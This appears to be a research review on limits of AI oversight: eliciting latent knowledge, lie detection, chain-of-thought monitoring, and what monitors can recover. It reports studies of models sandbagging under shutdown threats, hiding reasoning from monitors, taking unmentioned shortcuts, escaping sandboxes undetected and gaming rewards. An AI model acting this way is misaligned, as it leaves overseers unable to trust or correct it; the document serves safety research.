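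Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the AI considers most likely given what it has observed. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will occasionally repeat a wrong call, and is then honest but not truthful. They prove that, in suitable environments, the honest answer and the truthful answer are the same for a sufficiently capable AI whose observations determine the answer. Developers who could check every answer could therefore reward honesty in such an AI by rewarding correct answers.

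Real evaluators make mistakes, and Theorem 5.1 concerns those that the AI can learn to predict. An agent is *robustly capable* if it gets the best possible expected score under all the conditions considered. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

Suppose the evaluator decides that the sun shone on 90% of hazy days, when it actually shone on 30% of them. The honest answer is "no sun", but it earns a reward only 10% of the time, while "sun" earns one 90% of the time. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the sun shone on 80% of some other kind of day and the evaluator gets a random tenth of its verdicts wrong, it will still decide "sun" 74% of the time, so the honest answer, "sun", still earns a reward more often.

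More compute can make this problem worse. If hazy days make up 2% of the questions, honesty lowers the average score by only 1.6 percentage points. The theorem applies to agents that achieve the maximum score, and a briefly trained model might never learn to gain those 1.6 points. Longer training makes it more likely to do so.

Theorem 5.2 says that training may produce an evaluation simulator even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, provided the evaluator would make some in at least one situation outside it. The proof rests on the fact that, during training, the goal of giving the true answer and the goal of giving the evaluator's answer favour exactly the same behaviour. An AI that pursues the evaluator's answer everywhere therefore gets a perfect score in training, but gives wrong answers wherever the evaluator would be wrong.

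### What the theorems assume

The paper's title is stronger than Theorem 5.2, which shows only that training may produce an evaluation simulator and gives no probability that it will. The theorem assumes that the training method is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Given this assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately from the fact that both goals fit the training data.

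Real training methods aren't indifferent, because they reach some solutions much more easily than others. But the definition depends on what the developers know, so a bias they don't understand gives them no guarantee. They would need a reason to believe that training favours honest reporters. The impossibility result also covers only training methods that depend on the AI's behaviour, not those that use feedback based on its internal activity.

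Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables. The vault's predictor might instead track what is at every point in space and have no variable for "the diamond". An honest reporter would then have to search those points for something that people would call a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call the general problem *ontology identification*, and were unsure whether it made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty. Dropping the assumption of shared variables would therefore probably make honest reporting harder, whereas dropping the assumption of indifference could make it easier.

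Two other, narrower assumptions are that the AI is never mistaken about what it observes and that questions ask only for the value of a variable, not for causes. Theorem 5.1 also requires that the AI's answers affect the score directly, not by changing the world first. This requirement fits a weather reporter better than a system that operates a vault.

### Facts that more reasoning would reach

A fact can be latent because people haven't done enough reasoning, or because their evidence doesn't settle it. The discovery of Neptune, which Friedl and colleagues use as an example, involved both. Astronomers worked out the planet's existence and approximate position by reasoning from irregularities they had already observed in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle observed Neptune through a telescope, which provided the new evidence needed to correct the calculated position by one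 degree.

The same distinction applies to the vault. Suppose the machinery keeps a log of ten million entries, which together imply that the floor under the diamond opened for four seconds. Anyone with the building's plans and enough time could work this out, so the limit is computational. Debate may help here if the honest debater can find the decisive entries. But if the log and the footage would be the same whether or not someone had taken the diamond, no amount of reasoning about them would help.

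Friedl and colleagues note that an AI might know more because it has more compute, but they assume for their analysis that everyone makes the best possible use of what they know about the world. This assumption leaves out facts that people could work out by reasoning, so giving the evaluator more compute changes nothing in their theorems.

The original diamond problem is less clear-cut, because people see the planned actions as well as the footage. If they also knew exactly how the building works, they could in principle simulate the plan and discover the tampering. But the plan might exploit a fact about transistors that people don't know and the predictor learned from its training data. People would then need that data or another way to learn the fact.

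Christiano and colleagues also want a solution that takes only slightly more compute than training the AI without a reporter, and some of their counterexamples depend on this limit. More compute would solve only the part of their problem that people could work out from the information they have.

### Better sensors and better-informed labels

If a camera can be fooled, the obvious response is to add more sensors, such as a scale under the diamond or cameras pointed at one another. This addresses the information-theoretic limit by adding a new kind of observation. If a theft changes the scale's reading, people can label cases they couldn't have labeled from the camera alone.

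But the AI system chooses plans whose predicted sensor readings look good, so it may find one that fools the scale as well, perhaps by leaving a fake of the same weight. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors, which make tampering harder, but don't want to rely on them. The sensors may still fail against a sufficiently capable planner, and developers would have to keep improving them indefinitely to stay ahead of their own system.

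Developers could also get correct labels for cases that fool most people. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive observers, and then report what really happened. Suppose the operator could exploit any of 100 software flaws, and the observers check only a few and miss the one used. A reporter that imitates these observers will get some labels wrong.

However, a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all 100 flaws, will get them right. It is still an evaluation simulator and will miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but finding an explanation people can understand may take far more compute than making a good prediction. A future version of AlphaFold might predict a protein's shape long before we have enough compute to explain why it folds that way. The evaluation simulator would then imitate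 a person as well informed as the available compute allows.

Each improvement leaves fewer cases in which the evaluation simulator gives wrong answers. That may be enough in practice if people and their assistants learn to recognise every kind of tampering the AI system can carry out. But Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however capable the system becomes, so it isn't enough for them.

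Another proposal is to search for the picture of the world that would let people make the best predictions, and have people adopt it. This could close the gap in knowledge, but the best picture might leave out diamonds and thieves. People could then predict the footage without knowing how to answer the original question.

### Rewarding simple or fast reporters

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, developers could add a penalty for some feature that only the evaluation simulator should have. Such penalties don't provide new evidence about the diamond. They are assumptions about which of two equally successful reporters is more likely to be honest. Christiano and colleagues describe a counterexample to each one they tried:

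| What training penalises | Why this might favour honesty | Counterexample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity | A simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor may be more complex |
| Computation time | An honest reporter can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Imitating people may be faster if the training cases are easy for them |
| Using late steps of the prediction | The diamond's fate matters, not the final footage | A thief may secure the fake picture before deciding whether to steal |
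| Working with many different predictors | A translation fits only one predictor | A simulator can check for the expected predictor and answer with nonsense if it finds another |
| Inconsistent answers across similar cases | A simulator reports tampering only when people could see it | A simulator may also learn to look consistent |

Penalizing a reporter for longer computation is reasonable, but it can backfire. Suppose a thief sets up a fake picture of the diamond. At that point, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but still uncertain whether the thief will take it. If the question is whether the diamond is safe, the reporter can reduce its computation by stopping there and answering "yes".

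Christiano and colleagues reject a method if it fails for even one plausible predictor, so the counterexamples don't show that these penalties would usually fail. The penalty on computation time looked the most promising, because the predictor has already done much of the computation an honest reporter needs. The researchers couldn't rule out a set of training cases in which an honest reporter would be fast enough for training to favor it. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that the problem has a solution even in the worst case at about 50%.

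A result about human preferences gives another reason to doubt that simplicity is a good guide. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) studied whether an observer can infer what people want from their actions when they don't always choose well. For example, a chess player who gives away a queen may have blundered while trying to win, played well while trying to lose, or followed a habit without preferring either result.

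Any behaviour fits many combinations of goals and ways of choosing, and even observing a person in every possible situation wouldn't show which one is correct. Preferring the simplest combination doesn't solve this. "This person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do" is barely more complex than a description of the behaviour itself, while an accurate account of human goals and biases may be much more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and that observation can't supply them.

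Explaining the chess player is in one respect harder than the diamond problem, because the rival explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, much like the two small circuits that both explained one network's output. In the diamond problem, the honest reporter and the evaluation simulator give different answers when the camera shows a flawless fake, so a correct label for that case would tell them apart. Developers can also examine the reporter's internals.

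### Reading the answer from a model's internals

An honest reporter and an evaluation simulator compute their answers differently even when the answers are the same. Recording internal activity therefore adds information that labels don't provide, and could overcome the information-theoretic limit on labels. But someone still has to recognise which part of the activity represents the truth. A probe trained only on cases people can label might instead find the part that represents what people would believe.

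Some methods avoid labels by looking for a property that truth should have. For example, a statement and its negation should receive opposite answers. But many other features have this property too, including whether a certain person would agree with a statement. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such methods find truth when other features are more prominent. It also tested training on easy labelled tasks and applying the result to harder ones, the same strategy as training the vault's reporter on clear cases.

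In one test, a language model had to identify which of two solutions to a school maths problem was correct. When the researchers added a remark that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they instead added extra punctuation to a solution, accuracy usually changed by less than five points, presumably because punctuation is less prominent to the model.

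Another test used political statements labeled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were correct, almost every method's predictions matched the political labels better than the factual ones. The only exceptions were combinations of many probes of one type.

The methods also had trouble recognising malicious computer commands when at least 99% of their training examples were safe. Only a probe trained on an easy labelled task, comparing the sizes of numbers, had an AUROC above 0.75 (guessing scores 0.5). It reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. The larger model helped here, but without labels developers wouldn't know when a larger model had helped.

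The search can fail completely if the concept people have in mind isn't prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method had no labels to learn this preference from and did no better than guessing. Canavan and colleagues' results show that truth isn't always the most prominent concept, though it is a more natural one than a preference for poems that mention the sun.

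### Detecting lies

A lie detector has a narrower task than an honest reporter, because it only has to recognise when a model states something it believes to be false. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. They asked a question neutrally, recorded the model's answer as its belief, then asked again under pressure and looked for contradictions. In one setting, they told a model it would be shut down if it played chess too well, and it chose a losing move that it had avoided without that threat.

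They then trained models to recognise half of the types of lie and tested them on the other half. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the familiar types but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on the unfamiliar ones, barely better than asking the models without any extra training. Longer training and more varied examples didn't close the gap. A much larger model reached 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers simply asked it whether there had been a lie.

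A model may not always have hidden knowledge to detect. In another setting, the examples in the prompt taught models to choose the answer marked with a star, but their explanations didn't mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to tell why it chose an answer, and so would be inventing a reason rather than concealing one. Their labels were also uncertain, as about a quarter changed when another AI model reviewed them with all the available information.

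In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving wanted cases in which the model clearly believed the opposite of what it said, so they produced 13 models with hidden beliefs that could be verified in the models' written reasoning. They tested four lie detectors on these and on 31 other models whose prompts told them to lie or gave them some other reason to. On the prompted lies, all four detectors worked better with more capable models.

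But the detectors that used internal activity or word probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained models. Only an AI judge that read the written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 82%. It did well partly because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

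EleutherAI, a research group, reviewed a lie-detection contest in which each of five linear probes gave significantly reversed results on at least one dataset unlike its training data.

Developers might also use a detector's verdicts as feedback in training, but the model could then learn to fool the detector, just as the vault's system might learn to fool the camera. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), training against a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion. The training reduced deception when the detector caught a high share of lies, when the model learned from answers it hadn't generated during that training, and when a strong penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. Extra compute alone doesn't meet these conditions, which depend on the detector and the training method.

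### Models that hide what they know

Researchers can test elicitation directly by giving a model a secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information but deny having it:

- One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it.
- One followed encoded instructions in its prompt and refused to reveal them.
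- One gave advice suited to a man or a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender.

Another AI model then tried to guess each secret. The most effective method was to write the beginning of the secretive model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. Methods that examined internal activity also improved the guesses, but by less. The researchers had to train these secrets into the models, so the secrets may be easier to extract than knowledge a model conceals for other reasons.

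*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies a more natural case. Some Chinese models give false or evasive answers about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but occasionally answer correctly. The researchers asked 90 questions on 12 topics, collected ten answers to each question, and checked them against more than 1,500 known facts.

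The best method for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, was further training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. The share of facts it revealed rose from 26% to 73%, though no method eliminated false answers. The extra facts must have come from the model itself, because the new training data didn't contain them.

Some methods seem to have worked by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations helped, as did further training on ordinary chat data. These methods might not work on an uncensored model that has learned to say what its evaluator expects.

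A more basic difference from the diamond problem is that Casademunt and colleagues already knew the facts, so they could choose the most effective version of each method and measure how much it revealed. Overseers who didn't know the facts couldn't distinguish a method that reveals 73% of them from one that produces plausible falsehoods. The experiments show that models can hold knowledge they don't report, and that people can extract much of it if they know what to look for.

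Larger models have more accurate beliefs but aren't more honest about them. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found this by measuring separately whether models' beliefs were correct and whether their statements matched those beliefs.

### Training for a better evaluator than the real one

Developers can try to make honesty easier to learn than imitation of the evaluator. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a method for training an honest persona that reviews a model's answers. The training reviews have to contain information that isn't visible in the answers, because otherwise the model can do well by imitating someone who sees only the answers. The AI that writes the reviews therefore sees a prompt that encourages bias, a prompt that doesn't, and which of the two produced each answer.

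The method resembles having a trusted person operate the vault and report what happened. It rules out a persona that imitates someone who sees only the answers, but not one that imitates a reviewer who has also seen the prompts. It can still work if honesty is easier to learn than imitating that reviewer.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told a model during training how reliable its evaluator was. After training, they told it that the evaluator was ideal, although it had never trained with one. The hope is that the model understands this description well enough to give the answers an ideal evaluator would reward. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, this is a reason to expect that training isn't indifferent.

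In one experiment, a model had to judge whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. The reward partly favoured agreeing with the user, and each prompt stated how strongly. Without these statements, the trained model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. With them, it accepted 21.6% when the prompt described the evaluator as not suggestible at all. Random statements had no such effect. The results varied a lot between runs, and in three of the nine runs the model didn't learn to use the statements.

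However, the reward in this experiment depended on the correct sum. When the user was wrong, the model received one point for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing, depending on the evaluator. Honesty therefore scored higher whenever agreeing earned less than one point, and the model could learn from the descriptions when that was so. In the vault, when the camera shows a flawless fake, the evaluator can't see the theft and so can't reward an honest report of it.

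## What monitors can learn from outputs and written reasoning

When developers can't rely on a model to report the information it has, they can still watch what it does. A *monitor* is a person or program, often another AI model, that reviews an AI system's activity for signs of misbehaviour. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well we can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

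The simplest monitors receive only outputs, such as answers, code and commands. Others also receive the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A monitor can also use internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word.

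### Analysis can't add evidence

The *data-processing inequality* is a theorem about what anyone can learn from a record. If a monitor computes a verdict V from a record R, the verdict can't reveal more about a fact Y than the record does:

I(Y; V) ≤ I(Y; R).

Here I is the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds because any test on the verdict can be run on the record by first computing the verdict. For the same reason, no analysis can increase the total variation distance between two kinds of record.

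For example, suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in half of its runs. In 40% of those runs, its written reasoning mentions the shortcut. In another 30%, the reasoning contains clues that only a careful reader would put together. In the remaining 30%, the reasoning has the same distribution as in honest runs, where it never contains mentions or clues. A monitor that detects only open mentions classifies 70% of all runs correctly, and one that also detects the clues classifies 85% correctly. No monitor that reads only this reasoning can do better, however much compute it has.

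A monitor can use prior knowledge, such as how this model usually writes when it cheats, to interpret the record. That knowledge doesn't help with the remaining 30% of shortcut runs, where the reasoning is the same as in honest runs.

An ideal monitor never does worse with a fuller record, because it can ignore whatever it doesn't need, but real monitors sometimes do worse, for example when a misleading justification in the reasoning distracts them.

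How much the written reasoning helps a monitor depends on the question the monitor has to answer. Whether code contains a certain flaw depends only on the code and the task, so a monitor with unlimited compute wouldn't need the reasoning, though reading it saves a real monitor work. But the same flawed code may come from an honest mistake or deliberate sabotage. A monitor that sees only the code then faces an information-theoretic limit, which more compute can't remove but the reasoning may.

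Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate how much an ideal monitor can gain from the reasoning. They compare one that sees the prompt X and the reasoning Z with one that sees only the prompt. If Y is some property of the output, the gain in accuracy is at most

√(2 · I(Y; Z | X)).

Information is measured here in nats, and learning the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers provides about 0.69 nats. If the reasoning carries only 0.005 nats about the property, reading it can improve accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The reasoning can also contain a lot of information about the output but none about the property. For example, it might reveal which programming language the model will use but not whether the code will cheat.

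### Two coarse monitors can be enough

Mahran's single-author theory paper on what evaluators can't tell apart gives an all-or-nothing version of the same idea, with no new experiments. Its one axiom is that an agent's behaviour depends on its input only through what the agent perceives of that input. This axiom rules out monitors that remember earlier cases, and it treats any random choice a monitor makes as part of the input.

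Under this axiom, an added monitor helps only if it separates cases that the existing monitors confuse. Suppose an agent has to repair a program. It either repairs it properly or takes a shortcut that merely makes the tests pass, and it believes either that it is being tested or that it is in real use. One monitor reads the code and another reads the reasoning:

| Case | Code monitor | Reasoning monitor |
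| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Proper repair, agent believes it is in a test | repair | test |
| 2. Proper repair, agent believes it is in real use | repair | real use |
| 3. Shortcut, agent believes it is in a test | shortcut | test |
| 4. Shortcut, agent believes it is in real use | shortcut | real use |

If the four cases are equally likely, either monitor alone can identify the case half the time, and the two together can always identify it. An overseer needs both to find out whether the agent behaves well only when it expects a test.

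A third monitor that raises an alarm only in case 4 would help if either of the first two were used alone, but it would add nothing to the pair, because together they already separate all four cases.

The rule doesn't measure how useful a distinction is. A monitor passes the test even if it can tell apart only one pair of extremely rare cases, and a monitor that can tell two cases apart may still judge them wrongly.

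Mahran also considers a model that controls one of the records. If the model controls what its reasoning shows, it can make case 4 look like case 3, because only the reasoning monitor distinguishes them. But it can't make case 4 look like a proper repair, because the code monitor would show the shortcut. In general, a model that controls one record can hide only the distinctions that every other record misses. This assumes that the overseer compares the records, and that the other records stay accurate whatever the model does to the one it controls.

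It may also be hard for a model to alter its reasoning without affecting its answer, since it produces both in one computation. Mahran cites tests by Li and others in which models underperformed on purpose. A monitor missed 2–6% of the successful attempts to underperform when the models hadn't been told about the monitor, and 16–36% when they had. But trying to hide the underperformance also made most models less likely to achieve it.

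### Written reasoning is becoming a poorer record

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that the usefulness of written reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models still struggled to control what their reasoning showed.

In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from the tests.

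One test measured the difficulty of the maths problems that models can solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. This shows that models can now do more reasoning without leaving a written record, but the test did not measure how often they do so when they are free to write.

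AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how often models omit such content in ordinary use.

In a third test, AISI told models to escape from simulated *sandboxes*, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

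The 45% figure doesn't show which limit caused the monitor to fail. The successful actions may have looked exactly like harmless ones, or they may have contained clues that a better monitor would have noticed.

Training affects how much a model writes down. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, using two indirect measures: how well models reason without writing, and how well they control what they write. Models reasoned better without writing if their base model predicted text more accurately (had lower *perplexity*). Some changes in architecture also improved reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they write. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect scaling to make models harder to monitor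 through their written reasoning.

Extra compute can therefore make oversight harder if developers spend it on the model being monitored. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all leading laboratories to publish their own figures. The post also mentions reports that Astra has a looped architecture, which runs the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before the model writes each word.

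The trend isn't uniform. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody noticed when it came out because the test for this didn't exist yet.

### When training penalises what a model writes

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe an accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google examined a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the frequency of terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

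If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones fallen only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have registered an improvement. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

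In a similar accident, OpenAI graded the reasoning of several models in its GPT-5 series, but it found no clear loss of monitorability. It couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects enough pressure of this kind to do damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the incident would otherwise have caused. The damage may depend on how strong the penalty is and how long it lasts.

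### What a better monitor could recover

Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts because they left traces in the solutions, so a monitor that also read the solutions could catch some of them. Even a monitor that reads only the reasoning might improve by noticing subtler clues. But if a model's reasoning has the same distribution whether or not it takes a shortcut, no monitor can detect the shortcut from the reasoning alone, however capable it is.

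Anwar and colleagues divide a real monitor's shortfall, compared with an ideal monitor that reads the same reasoning, into two parts:

- The *information gap* is the monitor's failure to predict what output the model's reasoning will lead to. A monitor that knows the model better has a smaller gap.
- The *elicitation error* is its failure to judge that output correctly. A more capable monitor, or one with more compute per case, makes fewer such errors.

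There can be an information gap even when the reasoning contains everything the monitor needs, so the gap isn't an information-theoretic limit, despite its name. A copy of the monitored model has no information gap, since it makes the same predictions as the original. This fits Stickland and Korbak's finding, which Anwar and colleagues cite, that a model trained to hide messages in its reasoning was its own best monitor. For current models, Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be a larger problem than the information gap.

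We can test what a better monitor could recover by using runs for which we know the truth independently, perhaps from hidden tests. We keep the record fixed and improve the monitor by giving it more compute, training it on labelled runs, or using a copy of the monitored model. If accuracy rises, the record already held the missing information. Once accuracy stops rising, any information still missing may be absent from the record, or it may be there but impossible to extract with any feasible analysis, as with the pseudorandom strings.

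A more direct check measures how well the reasoning predicts the model's own output. Anwar and colleagues have a model attempt a prompt 16 times. For each output, they compare its probability given the reasoning that led to it with its average probability given the reasoning from all 16 attempts. If the two are always equal, the reasoning contains no information about the output, and so none about any property that depends only on the prompt and the output. However, with a limited number of attempts, this method tends to underestimate how much information the reasoning contains, so a low result needs to be confirmed with more attempts.

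Standard monitorability scores don't make this distinction. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, describes a score that multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor flags by the share of good cases it leaves alone. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores 0. If the score falls from one model to the next while the monitor stays the same, we know that this monitor learns less from the new model's records, but not whether a better monitor would also learn less.

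### Training models to leave a better record

Developers can also train a model to write more informative reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on coding, maths and translating theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Each task allowed a shortcut. In the maths task, for example, any negative number counted as a correct answer.

In the maths and translation tasks, the models learned to write genuine-looking reasoning and then take the shortcut, even though nobody had penalised their reasoning. Rewarding the models for passing a monitor made the problem worse in all three tasks. Adding a reward for reasoning that predicted the output kept the monitor accurate in the coding and maths tasks, and the models stopped cheating or never started. The reward helped less in the translation task, where some cheating remained.

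An AI judge also rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 and found that it could be easy to follow but incomplete. It scored above 3.9 for being easy to follow under every form of training. But in the coding task, its completeness scored only 0.8 when training rewarded passing the tests alone, compared with 2.6 when training rewarded both passing the monitor and informative reasoning.

A model might game the new reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) told a larger model that its evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The model then stated the answer at least twice in 55% of its attempts, compared with 4% under an ordinary prompt. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of these attempts. Bakker and Anwar also report that the reward improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had deteriorated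 for different reasons, including training against a monitor.

### Token probabilities and internal activity

A model's text shows which token it chose at each step, but not the probabilities it gave to all the possible tokens. *Entropy* measures how spread out those probabilities are. If two tokens have a 50% chance each, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a 99% chance and the other 1%, it is about 0.08 bits.

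*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) tested whether entropy helps to detect invented answers. Entropy achieved an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for answer length and at most 0.70 for combinations of textual features. When a supervisor could check only 10%, 20% or 30% of answers, choosing them by entropy improved accuracy by a modest 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points over methods that used only text. For citations the signal reversed, because models produced invented references with more confidence than real ones.

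They also prove that supervision based on text alone can fail regardless of the model's size. For example, a model might be asked what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should give the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. A model that sees only the question can't do the right thing in both cases. Giving the model access to documents could solve this, but the supervisor still has to reward the right behaviour. If checking the study takes more resources than the supervisor has, a made-up answer looks the same in both cases and earns the same reward.

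The second result depends on the supervisor's budget. If the budget allowed a search for the study, the supervisor would gain a new observation and the proof would no longer apply. The proof also assumes that the supervisor sees exactly the same thing in both cases, but in the experiments the text carried some information. For example, the models' stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, so reversing it would give an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.72. This would work only as long as the models remained more confident when wrong than when right.

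Activations, the numbers a network computes internally, are a still more detailed record, and developers can read them with probes. Mahran notes that a probe can show that a model distinguishes two cases, but if a probe finds no difference, the model may still distinguish them, because the probe can merge two different internal states.

Whether internal signals add information also depends on what else the overseer has. An overseer with the weights and the complete text, including the prompt, can rerun the model and recompute its activations and token probabilities. Recording them saves that overseer compute, but they still have to be interpreted. A customer who receives only the text can't recompute them, so they would be new evidence. But if nothing the model read depends on whether Dr. Yamamoto's study exists, the activations won't reveal whether it does, and someone has to look for the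 study.

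## Which research programmes assume that compute is the only limit

Lechner and colleagues say the field treats AI's advantage over people as largely computational. They think AI systems are more likely to be ahead because they have learned facts about the universe that people haven't. If the researchers are right about the field, its plans may overlook obstacles that more compute can't remove. For example, a monitor can miss a fact because nothing it reads depends on that fact, and a faster monitor would miss it too.

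Their doubt that any AI will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems rests on the *extended Church–Turing thesis*, the hypothesis that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical device. If the thesis is true, even a superhuman AI can't do more than an efficient quantum algorithm can.

But the thesis doesn't limit how far ahead an AI can be on problems of ordinary size. A model that reads a million pages while a person reads ten has a purely computational advantage, even though no hard complexity class is involved. The 2023 version of debate assumes such a gap, with an AI that works through many steps and a person who checks one. So the argument counts more against the original theory of debate, in which the AIs can solve problems in PSPACE, than against later versions.

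The source of an AI's advantage also doesn't determine what its overseer needs. AlphaFold learned regularities from known protein structures, but a laboratory can check one of its predictions by measuring the protein, without learning those regularities. An overseer needs the AI's knowledge only when there is no other practical way to check the result. The real disagreement is over how often that happens.

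### What people can check with enough compute

Mathematics provides the best evidence for relying on compute. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. At five seconds a line, one person would need about 12 years of full-time work to read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. A second, independently written checker took about 28 minutes on 80 threads.

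The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof meets four conditions:

1. The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers accept the proof.

Computers can test the last three, but people who know what the hypothesis means must test the first. They only have to read a two-line definition and the definitions it builds on.

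The overseer didn't have to understand the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers, and its 265-page draft of November 22 still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove. It also made no difference to the overseer whether Claude had found the proof by brute calculation or by an intuition that no mathematician shares. But the overseer did need an exact definition of success, and nobody has an exact two-line definition of a safe plan.

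*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues informally that lack of time is the main obstacle. An AI system takes many actions, and people could judge almost any one of them if they investigated it for long enough. For example, if an AI submits a change to a company's software, a reviewer can study the code, the tests and the full record of the AI's work. The reviewer doesn't have to know the best solution to judge how good this one is or whether it adds a security hole, but would struggle to review every change this thoroughly.

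On this view, a developer mainly has to decide how to use its reviewers' time. In 10,000 hours, they can give 600,000 one-minute verdicts or 1,000 ten-hour ones. The careful verdicts may be the better choice if large models can learn from few examples, and the post calls for research on this trade-off. It acknowledges that some actions would be too subtle to judge even with a project's entire budget. But it says much of the risk is likely to come from early models that aren't much smarter than people, and calls it implausible that their dangerous actions would be that subtle.

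A commenter who had worked on doubly-efficient debate agreed, and called that protocol the purest case of a quantitative problem. The commenter thought that obfuscated arguments start to bring back the difficulties that aren't quantitative.

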